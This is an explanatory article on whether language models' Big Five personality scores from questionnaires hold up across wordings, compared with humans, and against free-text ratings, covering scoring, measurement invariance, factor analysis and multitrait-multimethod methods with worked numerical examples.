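# Do language models show the same personality on questionnaires and in free text? Measurement invariance of model trait profiles

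## What is a language model's personality profile?

A language model is a program that continues text. When given the statement "I see myself as someone who is talkative" and a scale from 1 to 5, it will usually return a number. Researchers collect dozens or hundreds of these numbers, average them for each trait, and call the result the model's personality profile. A profile is the set of trait scores that one method produces for one model. It might put a model at 4.8 out of 5 on agreeableness and 1.4 on neuroticism, in the same format as a person's test report.

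Researchers began giving personality questionnaires to language models in about 2022. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) turned questionnaire items into a multiple-choice test for models, and Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 two questionnaires that psychologists had validated on people. A year later, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, set out to apply to models the checks that test developers use on a new human questionnaire. By 2024, *AI Psychometrics* had proposed psychological inventories as general diagnostic tools for studying and comparing models.

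Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) point out in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that much now depends on these scores. People choosing between assistants want to know how each will behave. Safety assessors want to know whether a model tends towards risky or harmful choices, and social scientists use models to answer surveys in place of human participants. All of them need a score that reflects the model itself and would hold up on a different questionnaire. To test whether the scores do this, we need to know how they are produced.

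### Traits and the Big Five

A trait is a lasting tendency that differs between respondents and that an observer infers from many answers or acts. One rude email shows little about its writer, but psychologists describe someone who is short with colleagues, strangers and relatives for years as low in agreeableness. Because traits can't be observed directly, statisticians treat them as latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that they assume underlie the observed answers.

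The Big Five, the standard model of human traits, has five such variables. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and a taste for art. Conscientiousness covers order, persistence and reliability. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy. Agreeableness covers compassion, respectfulness and trust in others. Neuroticism is the tendency towards anxiety, low mood and a volatile temper. Each trait is a matter of degree, so the Big Five places people along a scale rather than sorting them into types such as extraverts and introverts.

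These dimensions summarise which answers people tend to give together. People who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves assertive, and test developers use such patterns to build questionnaires. In *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, Johnson (2014) describes how one of these questionnaires, the IPIP-NEO, was built. Its developers started with 1,252 candidate items and people's scores on an established commercial inventory. They kept items that closely tracked a score and dropped any that made a scale less consistent. Johnson then shortened the questionnaire using answers from 21,588 internet users. Judgement about content played a part, but the main evidence for putting two items on one scale was that human respondents answered them alike. That evidence may not apply when a language model answers the questionnaire.

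### The questionnaires

Studies of language models mainly use three questionnaires, two of which are versions of the Big Five Inventory. The older version, the BFI-44, has 44 short phrases, such as "is talkative" for extraversion, and takes a person five to ten minutes. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) revised it to 60 items, twelve per trait, such as "is compassionate, has a soft heart" for agreeableness. It also renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness", though studies of models mostly keep the older names.

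The IPIP-NEO is much longer, with 300 items, ten for each of thirty narrower traits, called facets. Johnson's short form has 120 items. One of the neuroticism items is "Worry about things." The questionnaire comes from the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection of more than 3,000 items, so anyone can paste it into a prompt without permission.

All three questionnaires contain reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates a low level of the trait. For instance, agreeing with "Remain calm under pressure" on the IPIP-NEO lowers the neuroticism score.

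### From prompt to score

This example uses an invented chat assistant, Model M, and the phrase "tends to find fault with others", a reverse-keyed agreeableness item in both the BFI-44 and the BFI-2.

The prompt consists of an instruction, the item and the answer options. For the BFI-44, *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) tells the model that some characteristics may or may not apply to it and asks for the number that shows how far it agrees, which is close to the instruction that people receive. The template in *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) defines a five-point scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") and allows only a number as a reply. Meyer and colleagues open a fresh chat for every item in their main condition, so that one answer cannot influence the next. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, administered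 the BFI-2 both with a fresh chat for each item and in a single conversation, which is closer to how a person fills in a questionnaire.

A model's response to a questionnaire item depends on its training. A developer first trains the network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. A base model that receives one questionnaire item may write another item instead of answering, because items follow one another in questionnaires. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and has roughly the manner its developer intended.

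An assistant will normally answer a questionnaire item, but it may instead reply that it is an AI and cannot make such an assessment. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) avoided these scripted refusals with the instruction "Answer as if you were a person". The model then gives a rating, but it may be describing a typical person instead of itself.

The researcher then extracts the answer. If the model writes freely, a short script can pick the number out of the reply. With an open model, software can also restrict the output to the valid options. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and Serapio-García and colleagues ranked the answer options by that probability instead of having the model write a reply. If Model M gives "2" a probability of 0.55 and every other option a lower one, its answer is 2, "disagree a little". *Identifying and Manipulating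 the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) used an older procedure, in which the model filled a gap in the item itself ("I am … the life of the party").

Model M's 2 still needs to be reversed, because disagreement with a fault-finding statement indicates high agreeableness. The scorer subtracts the answer from 6, so the 2 becomes a 4. The International Personality Item Pool's *Converting IPIP Item Responses to Scale Scores* gives the same rule, assigning "very inaccurate" 5 points on a reverse-keyed item and 1 point on a forward-keyed one. The Item Pool adds up the points of a scale, while *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) averages them, which keeps the result between 1 and 5.

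Here are Model M's answers to the four BFI-2 items that make up the trust facet of agreeableness:

| Item | Keying | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to find fault with others | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Has a forgiving nature | forward | 5 | 5 |
| Is suspicious of others' intentions | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Assumes the best about people | forward | 4 | 4 |

The four scores average 4.25. Suppose Model M scores 5, the maximum, on each of the other eight agreeableness items. The twelve scores then total 57, so its agreeableness score is 57/12, or 4.75. Calculating the other four traits the same way completes the profile.

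Reverse keying guards against response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. A respondent who answers 4 to every item, regardless of its content, scores 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones. The BFI-2 has equal numbers of each, so the average is 3, the neutral midpoint. Soto and John note that the openness scale of the BFI-44 has eight forward-keyed items and only two reverse-keyed ones. The same respondent would score 3.6 on that scale and look moderately open.

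### Four properties of a score

Model M's score of 4.75 might be the same on a repeat run, stay the same when the wording changes, mean what it would mean for a person, and match what the model writes. Discussions of model personality easily confuse these four properties, but a score can be perfectly repeatable without having any of the other three.

Suppose a research team gives Model M the same 60 items the next day, with the same settings, and gets 4.75 again. The score is repeatable, which is part of what psychologists mean by reliability, the share of score variation that is systematic and not noise. A program can easily repeat its answers, and even a script that printed "4" for every item would do so perfectly. Meyer and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable option.

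Psychologists often estimate reliability from a single sitting, by checking whether the items of a scale rise and fall together across respondents. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items whose average correlation with one another is *r*,

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

so twelve items with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of 0.89. A high alpha shows that something systematic moves the answers. The something could be agreeableness, or it could be a fondness for the upper end of the scale.

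Alpha also requires many respondents, and it is not obvious what counts as one. Sühr and colleagues ask whether a model such as GPT-4 is a single individual or a population from which each prompt draws a member. Meyer and colleagues count each of 56 models as one respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues instead get variation within a model. They put short self-descriptions such as "I like to remodel homes" before the items, vary the instructions, and collect 1,250 sets of answers. These self-descriptions are persona prompts, which instruct the model to answer as a described person or character. An alpha across models reflects differences between models, so it need not match an alpha across persona prompts, which reflects differences between the characters that one model can play.

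The team then rewords the questionnaire. "Tends to find fault with others" becomes "often points out what other people get wrong", and Model M, which answered 2 before, answers 4. Its agreeableness over all twelve reworded items drops to 3.5, and a repeat gives the same score. Both the old and new scores are repeatable, but they cannot both be Model M's agreeableness. Suppose Model N scores 4.1 on either version. Model M then ranks above it with the published items and below it with the paraphrases, so a buyer's comparison of the two mainly reflects which version the tester used. Changing the answer format can cause the same problem. In the example prompts of Serapio-García and colleagues, one asks for an accuracy rating from 1 to 5 and another asks for agreement on a scale from A to E.

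These two phrases arguably differ in meaning, since correcting errors is part of an assistant's job and finding fault is not. Comparing a model with human respondents helps check whether such a difference explains its answers. If people's answers barely change between two wordings and a model's change by two points, the difference in meaning is probably not the full explanation.

Suppose instead that Model M had scored 4.75 on every paraphrase. That score would suggest that a person was unusually warm and trusting. Whether it suggests the same about Model M depends on measurement invariance between groups, which requires people and models with the same trait level to have the same distribution of answers. In an example from Sühr and colleagues, a personality test is invariant between Boston and San Francisco if the same rule relates residents' traits to their answers in both cities.

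The BFI-2 item "starts arguments with others" shows how the link between a trait and an answer could differ for models. People who agree with the item tend to be less agreeable. A chat assistant only replies when someone writes to it, so both warm and cold assistants could truthfully answer 1 (disagree strongly). Because the item is reverse-scored, every model would then get 5 points, and the item would not help distinguish more agreeable models from less agreeable ones. If a scale had several such items, a moderately agreeable model would get a score that would be exceptional for a person. Rewording the item would not expose the problem, because every faithful paraphrase would still be about starting arguments. Researchers who use models as stand-ins for human participants depend heavily on measurement invariance, since they interpret a model's answers as they would a person's.

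Model M's agreeableness can also be measured from the free text it writes. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* reproduces a vignette for this trait in which a housemate repaints her own bedroom and then uses the leftover paint on yours. The model has to describe how it would feel and how it would handle the situation. Human raters or an LLM judge (a language model that rates the text of other models) can then score the reply from 1 to 5. Suppose Model M writes that it would bill the housemate and stop speaking to her, and the raters give the reply a 2, whereas Model M scored 4.75 on the questionnaire.

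Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Testing it between questionnaires and free text requires both scores from many models, because a single model cannot show whether models that report more agreeableness also write more agreeably. Serapio-García and colleagues apply the term to the correlation between two questionnaires, the IPIP-NEO and the BFI-44. That is a narrower test, because both are self-reports and a habit of giving flattering answers would raise the scores on both. The researchers also warn that consistent answers on an agreeableness scale need not reflect a tendency to behave agreeably in other tasks. Agreement between questionnaire scores and behavior is what matters to a safety assessor, who is concerned with what the model does outside a questionnaire.

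Even a clear mismatch would not show which measure is wrong. The raters may have mistaken bluntness for hostility, and dealing with an irritating housemate is only one of many situations in which agreeableness matters.

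## How is it tested whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in two groups?

Psychologists face this question whenever they translate a questionnaire or compare the scores of men and women. They usually write a statistical model of how the trait produces the answers, fit it to both groups, and check whether the same parameter values fit both.

### The definition

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, uses a definition that he credits to Mellenbergh. A set of answers X is measurement invariant with respect to a variable V if

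F(X | W, V) = F(X | W).

Here W is the trait, V is the respondent's group, and F is the distribution of answers, meaning how probable each answer is. The vertical bar means "given". In words, once we know a respondent's trait level, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers. For example, if the BFI-2 is invariant, then among respondents with the same level of agreeableness, models answer 5 on "is compassionate, has a soft heart" as often as people do.

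Invariance rules out only differences in the answers that do not come from the trait, so the two groups can still differ in agreeableness. V could also be the time of testing, the wording of the items or the answer format. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, apply the same reasoning to one set of respondents at two points in time. Invariance for one V does not guarantee invariance under a finer division. Meredith notes that a test can be invariant between the sexes but not once the researcher also splits them by age. In the same way, a questionnaire could work alike for people and assistants but not for base models.

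The definition also assumes a parent population in which it makes sense to measure the trait, and it is disputed whether people and language models form one. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that nobody can prove that models lack personality. Researchers can only test whether the human trait model explains the variation in models' answers as well as it does in people's. Wu and colleagues distinguish a latent variable, which an analyst computes from answers, from the theoretical concept it is supposed to represent. Even if the computed variable behaved the same way in both groups, models might not have what psychologists mean by agreeableness.

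### The common factor model

Nobody can observe W, so researchers cannot check the definition directly. They assume a particular link between trait and answer, the common factor model:

X*ᵢ* = τ*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ*W + ε*ᵢ*

or, in words, item score = intercept + loading × trait + error. The intercept τ is the expected answer of a respondent whose trait level is zero, which analysts usually set at the human average. The factor loading λ is the number of points by which the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, here one standard deviation among people. The error ε covers everything else that moves the answer, including chance and whatever is peculiar to the item. For each item this is a regression line, and invariance requires the same line in both groups.

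Suppose that the compassion item has an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.8 in people. A person of average agreeableness then has an expected answer of 3.0, and a person one unit higher has 3.8. Suppose that models have the same loading but an intercept of 3.8, perhaps because post-training rewards warm-sounding replies. A model of average agreeableness then has an expected answer of 3.8, the same as a person one unit above average. At every level of agreeableness, a model's expected answer is 0.8 higher than a person's, so someone comparing the two groups' means would mistake the difference in intercepts for a difference in agreeableness. Models can still be compared with each other, because the expected answers of two models one unit apart differ by 0.8, as they do for two people.

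Suppose the loading is only 0.2 for models. Two people who are 2 units apart on the trait differ by 1.6 points on the item, but two models the same distance apart differ by 0.4. A researcher who used the human loading of 0.8 to interpret that 0.4 would infer a trait difference of 0.5 instead of 2. The item is also a much noisier measure of the trait for models. If the trait has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.36 in both groups, the trait accounts for 64% of the variation in people's answers and 10% of the variation in models'.

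### Four levels of invariance

Researchers test the parts of the factor model in a fixed order. Each level in this table keeps the equalities of the levels above it and adds one more.

| Level | What must be equal in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which trait | The general pattern, but no scores |
| Metric (weak) | Loadings | How widely respondents vary on a trait, and how traits correlate |
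| Scalar (strong) | Intercepts | Average trait levels |
| Strict | Error variances | Individual scores, with equal precision |

If the loadings are equal, a unit of the trait has the same effect on the answers in both groups. Researchers can then ask, for example, whether agreeableness and conscientiousness are as strongly related in models as in people. They cannot yet say which group is more agreeable, because the intercepts may still differ, as they do by 0.8 in the example. Meredith stresses that testing for a difference in intercepts requires the item means as well as the covariances. Adding 0.8 to every model's answer leaves the correlations between items unchanged, so an analysis of correlations alone would miss the difference.

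Psychometricians disagree about whether the strict level is necessary. Jorgensen, Kite and colleagues (2018), in *Permutation Randomization Methods for Testing Measurement Equivalence and Detecting Differential Item Functioning*, hold that comparing trait averages does not require it. Meredith, whom Wu and colleagues follow, considers it necessary for fair decisions about individuals. Suppose a buyer rejects any respondent who scores below 3.5 on an item, and two respondents both have an expected score of 3.8. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other, the buyer rejects the first about 16% of the time and the second about 31%, although their traits are identical.

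Published studies often stop before testing the intercepts. Wu and colleagues cite a review from 2000 in which 99% of invariance studies in applied psychology had tested the loadings but only 12% had tested the intercepts. Most of those studies therefore had not tested whether group averages could be compared.

### Fitting the model

An analyst who does not want to assume a structure starts with exploratory factor analysis. It lets every item load on every factor and finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations in the data. If the BFI-2 works as intended, the twelve agreeableness items load strongly on one factor and close to zero on the other four, a pattern called simple structure.

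In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst fixes the pattern of loadings in advance. For example, the compassion item is allowed to load on agreeableness, while its other four loadings are fixed at zero. The software estimates the remaining values and calculates how far the model's covariances are from the observed ones. A multi-group analysis does this for both groups at once, first with only the pattern in common, then with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts, and finally with equal error variances. Each added equality makes the fit somewhat worse, and the analyst decides whether the loss is too large to be due to chance.

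The traditional criterion is the chi-square statistic, which grows as the model fits the data worse. Meredith, for example, analysed the scores of 86 women and 71 men on twelve cognitive tests, using the same three factors and the same loadings for both sexes. Chi-square was 143.27 when he allowed average scores on individual tests to differ between the sexes by more than the factors implied. It rose to 191.05 when he required the factors to account for all average differences, which added eight constraints. If scalar invariance held, chance would produce a rise of more than 15.5 only one time in twenty, so the rise of 47.8 is clear evidence against it. One of the tests concerned was general information, where Meredith thinks the men did better because they had more education.

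Chi-square has a well-known weakness. It grows with sample size, because it equals the misfit multiplied by one less than the number of respondents. Suppose that requiring equal loadings across groups on a twelve-item scale raises the misfit by 0.01. With 1,001 respondents, chi-square rises by 10, well under the limit of 19.7 for eleven constraints. With 10,001 respondents, it rises by 100, and the analyst rejects invariance over the same tiny discrepancy.

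### Fit indices and their cut-offs

Researchers therefore also report indices that adjust for sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which no items correlate, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses the misfit per degree of freedom:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²ᵦ − dfᵦ)

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

The subscript marks the baseline, N is the number of respondents, and the degrees of freedom (df) are the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters. Twelve items have 78 variances and covariances, and a one-factor model estimates 24 parameters, which leaves 54 degrees of freedom. With 301 respondents, a chi-square of 108, and a baseline chi-square of 1,146 on 66 degrees of freedom, CFI is 1 − 54/1,080 = 0.95 and RMSEA is about 0.058. These values just meet the most widely cited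 cut-offs, a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06, which Hu and Bentler proposed in 1999.

Human data often miss these cut-offs. Sühr and colleagues list an average CFI of 0.79 and an RMSEA of 0.13 for people's answers to the BFI-2 when each trait is modelled as a single factor. With three facets per trait, the figures improve to 0.90 and 0.09, and they reach or nearly reach the cut-offs when the model also includes a factor for the tendency to agree with everything. A study that reports poor fit for a language model should therefore also report the fit for people on the same questionnaire.

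To test each further level of invariance, researchers look at how much a fit index changes. Jorgensen and colleagues list three competing limits for the fall in CFI: 0.01 from Cheung and Rensvold (2002), 0.005 from Chen (2007) and 0.002 from Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008). If requiring equal loadings lowers CFI from 0.950 to 0.943, the questionnaire passes under Cheung and Rensvold's rule and fails under the other two. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, Putnick and Bornstein's *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (2016) reviewed 126 articles and found that psychologists decided 34% of their invariance tests using only indices like CFI.

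The main criticism of fixed limits is that the size of a chance fluctuation depends on features of the study such as sample size and number of items. In simulations, Jorgensen and colleagues found that fixed limits produced too many false alarms in small samples, and samples are usually small when the respondents are language models. They propose a permutation test instead, in which the analyst repeatedly shuffles the labels "person" and "model" at random among the respondents, refits the factor model and records the change in fit. If the real labels produce a larger change than nearly all the shuffled ones, the groups differ. The test also works when a slightly wrong factor model fits both groups equally badly. In that case, an analyst using the ordinary configural test would mistake the misfit for a difference between the groups.

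A simpler measure, Tucker's congruence coefficient, compares two columns of loadings, for example the loadings of the agreeableness items in people (λ) and in models (λ′):

φ = Σλ*ᵢ*λ′*ᵢ* / √(Σλ*ᵢ*² × Σλ′*ᵢ*²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient (φ), which compares the factor loadings of two groups, runs from −1 to 1. By convention, researchers treat a value of 0.95 or more as evidence of the same factor and 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity. If three items load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and 0.7, 0.8 and −0.6 in models, φ is only 0.51, because the third item loads in the opposite direction in models. But the coefficient ignores the overall size of the loadings. If every item loads 0.8 in people and 0.2 in models, φ is exactly 1, although metric invariance fails badly. High congruence therefore shows that the pattern of loadings is similar, but it isn't enough to justify comparing score differences.

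### When only some items differ

An invariance test covers many items at once, so a failure may come from only one or two of them. Psychometricians say an item shows differential item functioning if its loading or intercept differs between groups. Analysts can look for such items using modification indices, which estimate how much chi-square would fall if one equality constraint were dropped. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, compared factor analysis with item response theory as ways to test invariance, using mood ratings from Minnesota and China. Item response theory models the probability of each answer option at each trait level.

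If most items work the same way in both groups, the analyst can free the few that do not and compare the groups on the rest. Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén (1989) set out this procedure, called partial invariance. In *What to do when scalar invariance fails*, Marsh, Nagengast and colleagues (2016) call full scalar invariance "an unachievable ideal", but they also distrust repeatedly freeing the item with the largest modification index until the model fits. They extend the existing alignment method, which estimates group averages while tolerating many small differences in how items work across groups, and apply it to 44 questionnaire items from 30 countries.

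All of these methods detect items that differ from the others, so they cannot detect a bias that all items share. In the example with loadings of 0.8, if the intercepts of all twelve items were 0.8 higher for models, the data would be identical to those from a group that is truly one unit more agreeable, and the questionnaire would pass at the scalar level. Reverse-keyed items help if the bias is a habit of choosing high numbers, because after reverse-scoring, this habit shifts the intercepts of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, which the test can detect. They don't help if the bias is a habit of choosing whatever sounds kind, which raises both sets of intercepts and can be detected only with evidence from outside the questionnaire.

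### What counts as a respondent?

When people answer a questionnaire, each row of the data is one person, but with language models a row could be a model (as in Meyer and colleagues), a persona prompt (as in Serapio-García and colleagues), or a repeated run.

A buyer choosing between assistants needs an analysis across models, because a trait that does not distinguish one model from another does not help them choose. Researchers who want simulated survey participants need an analysis across persona prompts, to learn whether a model makes its talkative characters assertive as well. Variation across personas need not reveal anything about the model's own manner. If each row is a repeated run, the rows differ only because of the randomness in how the model picks its words.

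Variation between runs of one model differs from variation between models, much as variation within a person differs from variation between people. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* treats the human case as a separate problem. One person might talk more on days when she feels anxious, even if anxious people generally talk less than calm ones. Factor analyses of her diary and of a crowd would then give different results, and both would be correct. In *Position*, Sühr and colleagues give GPT-4 the BFI-2 100 times and find that the item about being inventive has a loading of 0.25 on openness, against 0.60 in a human sample. This compares variation between runs of one model with variation between people, so some of the gap could come from what is counted as a respondent. The researchers call it disputable to treat a model as a population, and they list the choice of statistical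 unit among the field's open problems.

### Runs are not independent respondents

Suppose that a study gives a questionnaire to 25 models 30 times each. The spreadsheet has 750 rows, but 30 runs of one model resemble each other far more than 30 people do. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters for estimating an average. With *m* runs per model, and with ρ as the share of the score variance that lies between models, N rows are worth about

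N / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent respondents. If ρ is 0.9, the 750 rows are worth about 28. An analyst who enters 750 in the chi-square formula multiplies the misfit by 749 instead of 24 and gets a result 31 times too large. Shuffling the rows in a permutation test would go wrong for the same reason, because it would separate runs that belong together.

The analyst can avoid this by averaging each model's runs and working with 25 rows, one per model, or by fitting a multilevel model, which estimates one factor structure between models and another within them. More runs make each model's average more precise but do not increase the number of models.

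The 25 models may not be independent either. *Position* mentions a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a small number of pre-trained ones. Five variants of one base model are more alike than five unrelated models. It is also unclear what a representative sample of language models would be, since new ones appear constantly and some are built only to write code.

### Answers that never vary

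Factor analysis explains variation, so it cannot use an item that every respondent answers the same way. The correlation between two items is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, so it is undefined if either standard deviation is zero. Meredith excludes this case by assuming that respondents with the same trait level still vary in their answers, but a single model at temperature zero violates that assumption.

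Raising the temperature does not always make a model's answers vary. Sühr and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without persona prompts at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and most items showed no variation at any setting. To create variation, they added 100 persona descriptions or, in another condition, set the first answer themselves and let the model continue. In the later GPT-4 experiment at temperature 1.0, 18 of the 60 items never varied and the researchers had to leave them out. Dropping these items changes the questionnaire and removes the ones on which the model is most consistent.

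Scores near the end of the scale cause a milder form of the problem. If nearly all assistants answer 5 to the compassion item, their scores vary little, and the correlations and loadings shrink. The item may then fail the metric test because the models really are extreme on the trait, not because it measures something else in them. The test result alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

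### Too few models

A full multi-group test needs many respondents in each group. The 60 items of the BFI-2 have 1,770 correlations, and the standard fitting method fails with fewer respondents than items. Even the 56 models in the study by Meyer and colleagues would be too few to fit all five traits at once. A researcher could test one twelve-item scale at a time, but would still have to estimate 12 loadings, 12 intercepts and 12 error variances from 56 respondents. With so little data, the test can easily miss a real difference, and as Wu and colleagues point out, a non-significant result is only weak evidence that the groups are equal.

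Persona prompts remove the shortage, because a researcher can write thousands of them, but the test is then about the characters that one model plays. Even a large sample may not give a usable test. Sühr and colleagues could not run a multi-group analysis on their persona data because the human factor model did not fit the models' answers well enough. The fit matters since equal loadings tell us little if the factor pattern is wrong.

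Comparing two wordings of a questionnaire is easier, because the same models can answer both. Model M's trait level cannot have changed between the published items and the paraphrases, so the drop in its agreeableness score comes from the wording. One model is enough to show this, without any factor analysis. With a few dozen models, the researcher can also check whether the new wording lowers all scores equally or changes how the models rank.

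## How can questionnaire answers be compared with free text?

Tests of equal loadings and intercepts require the same items in both conditions, but a questionnaire and model-written replies have no items in common. The BFI-2 includes the item "is compassionate, has a soft heart", whereas the free text might be Model M's reply about the housemate and the leftover paint. The analyst therefore has no pairs of loadings or intercepts to set equal.

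The scores also lack a common unit, so the gap between Model M's BFI-2 score of 4.75 and the raters' score of 2 proves little by itself. Researchers therefore ask the weaker question of whether both methods rank the models in the same order.

The usual measure is the correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* notes that *r* does not change when the scores are all multiplied by a constant or have a constant added to them. This lets researchers compare scores on different scales, but it also hides whether the scores are consistently too high or too low. For this reason, *From direct scoring to cue integration*, which predicts people's Big Five scores from what they say about pictures, warns that agreement in rank does not show that a method recovers the right values. A high correlation supports the claim that Model M is more agreeable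 than Model N, but not that Model M is very agreeable.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Questionnaire and free-text scores for a single trait can also correlate highly because both reflect something other than that trait. Generally upbeat models might score high on agreeableness by either method, and they would score high on extraversion too. A researcher has to measure more than one trait to detect this.

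Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, start from the idea that every score combines a trait with a method. An agreeableness score from a questionnaire reflects agreeableness and also how the respondent handles questionnaires. They propose measuring several traits with several methods and setting out all the correlations in one table. This invented matrix has two traits and two methods, with reliabilities in brackets:

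| | Agreeableness, questionnaire | Extraversion, questionnaire | Agreeableness, text | Extraversion, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, questionnaire | (0.95) | | | |
| Extraversion, questionnaire | 0.60 | (0.93) | | |
| Agreeableness, text | 0.20 | 0.05 | (0.45) | |
| Extraversion, text | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | (0.60) |

Convergent validity depends on how strongly different methods' measurements of the same trait correlate. Here the correlations are 0.20 for agreeableness and 0.40 for extraversion. Campbell and Fiske require these correlations to differ significantly from zero and to be large enough to justify further study.

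Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits can be told apart. The correlations between methods for the same trait, 0.20 for agreeableness and 0.40 for extraversion, should at least exceed the correlations that share neither trait nor method, and they do, since those are 0.05 and 0.10. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which are 0.60 and 0.35. Agreeableness falls below both, and extraversion exceeds only the 0.35. Campbell and Fiske also want the traits to be related in the same pattern whichever method is used, which a researcher can check only with three or more traits.

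Agreeableness and extraversion correlate at 0.60 when both are measured by questionnaire, but at 0.10 or less when each is measured by a different method. The 0.60 is a sign of method variance, the part of score variation that comes from how the researcher measured the trait and not from the trait. If the two traits were related in these models, they should also correlate across methods. More likely, some models give flattering answers to all the items.

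Campbell and Fiske found that human data often failed their tests. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In another study, 57 people's attitudes to their father and their boss correlated at 0.64 in an interview, which looked like evidence of a general attitude to authority. When the researchers took one attitude from the interview and the other from a checklist, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.08.

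The test is stricter when the methods differ more. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with the two at opposite ends of a continuum. Both methods in Serapio-García and colleagues' multitrait-multimethod matrix are questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also uses only questionnaires in its matrix for 25 models, although it separately compares self-reports with ratings of text. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) includes open-ended answers among its methods, and 68% of its tests on one set of personas met three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria at once.

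### Trait factors and method factors

The matrix can be turned into a factor model in which each score depends on a trait factor and a method factor:

X*ₜₘ* = τ*ₜₘ* + λ*ₜₘ*W*ₜ* + γ*ₜₘ*H*ₘ* + ε*ₜₘ*

This is the common factor model with one extra term. W*ₜ* is the trait, H*ₘ* is whatever a method adds to all the scores it produces, and γ is the loading on that method factor.

Suppose that all scores and factors have a variance of 1, that the factors are uncorrelated, and that the questionnaire score for agreeableness loads 0.5 on the trait and 0.8 on the method factor. The trait then accounts for 25% of the score's variance and the method for 64%. If the text score loads 0.4 on agreeableness, the two agreeableness scores correlate at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, as in the matrix. If the questionnaire score for extraversion loads 0.75 on the method factor, the two questionnaire scores correlate at 0.8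 × 0.75 = 0.60, even though the traits are uncorrelated. A questionnaire can therefore have a reliability of 0.95 when only a quarter of its variance comes from the trait it is meant to measure.

In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that the full version of such a model, which allows correlations among traits and among methods, often fails to reach a solution or returns impossible values such as negative variances. This happens even with simulated data that fit the model perfectly. Simpler versions, such as those that assume the methods are unrelated, are more stable, but experts disagree about which to use. Marsh and colleagues suggest estimating a separate latent variable for each combination of trait and method, then applying Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to the correlations between these variables. They demonstrate this on 18,047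 students, but a researcher with 25 language models will usually have to use the plain matrix.

Marsh and colleagues also object to treating method variance only as error. Campbell and Fiske had already noted that one tester's unwanted response habit can be the trait another tester wants to measure. For example, a tendency to describe oneself too favourably distorts a measure of agreeableness, but a safety assessor may well want to know which models have that tendency.

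### Generalizability theory

A study of language models varies the items, prompt wordings and runs as well as the traits and methods. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in scores among all of these conditions, called facets.

Some of this variation is harmless. If all models score lower on one item than on another, the ranking stays the same. The damage comes from interactions, where one model gains and another loses when the item, the prompt or the method changes. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance that would carry over to a new draw of conditions. For models tested with several methods and several runs per method, it is

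G = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × method)/*n*(methods) + σ²(noise)/(*n*(methods) × *n*(runs))].

More runs shrink only the noise, while more methods shrink the noise and the interaction.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied this to preferences, which are not personality traits but raise the same problem. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, free time and human oversight, using five prompt formats five times each. One format asked the model to choose between two outcomes. Another offered points at a rising cost and recorded when the model stopped taking them. What he wanted to measure was a model's own pattern of preferences across the outcomes. The part of this pattern that stayed the same in every format had a variance of 0.0279, the part that changed with the format 0.1963, and the noise 0.3279. The coefficient is therefore

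0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.35.

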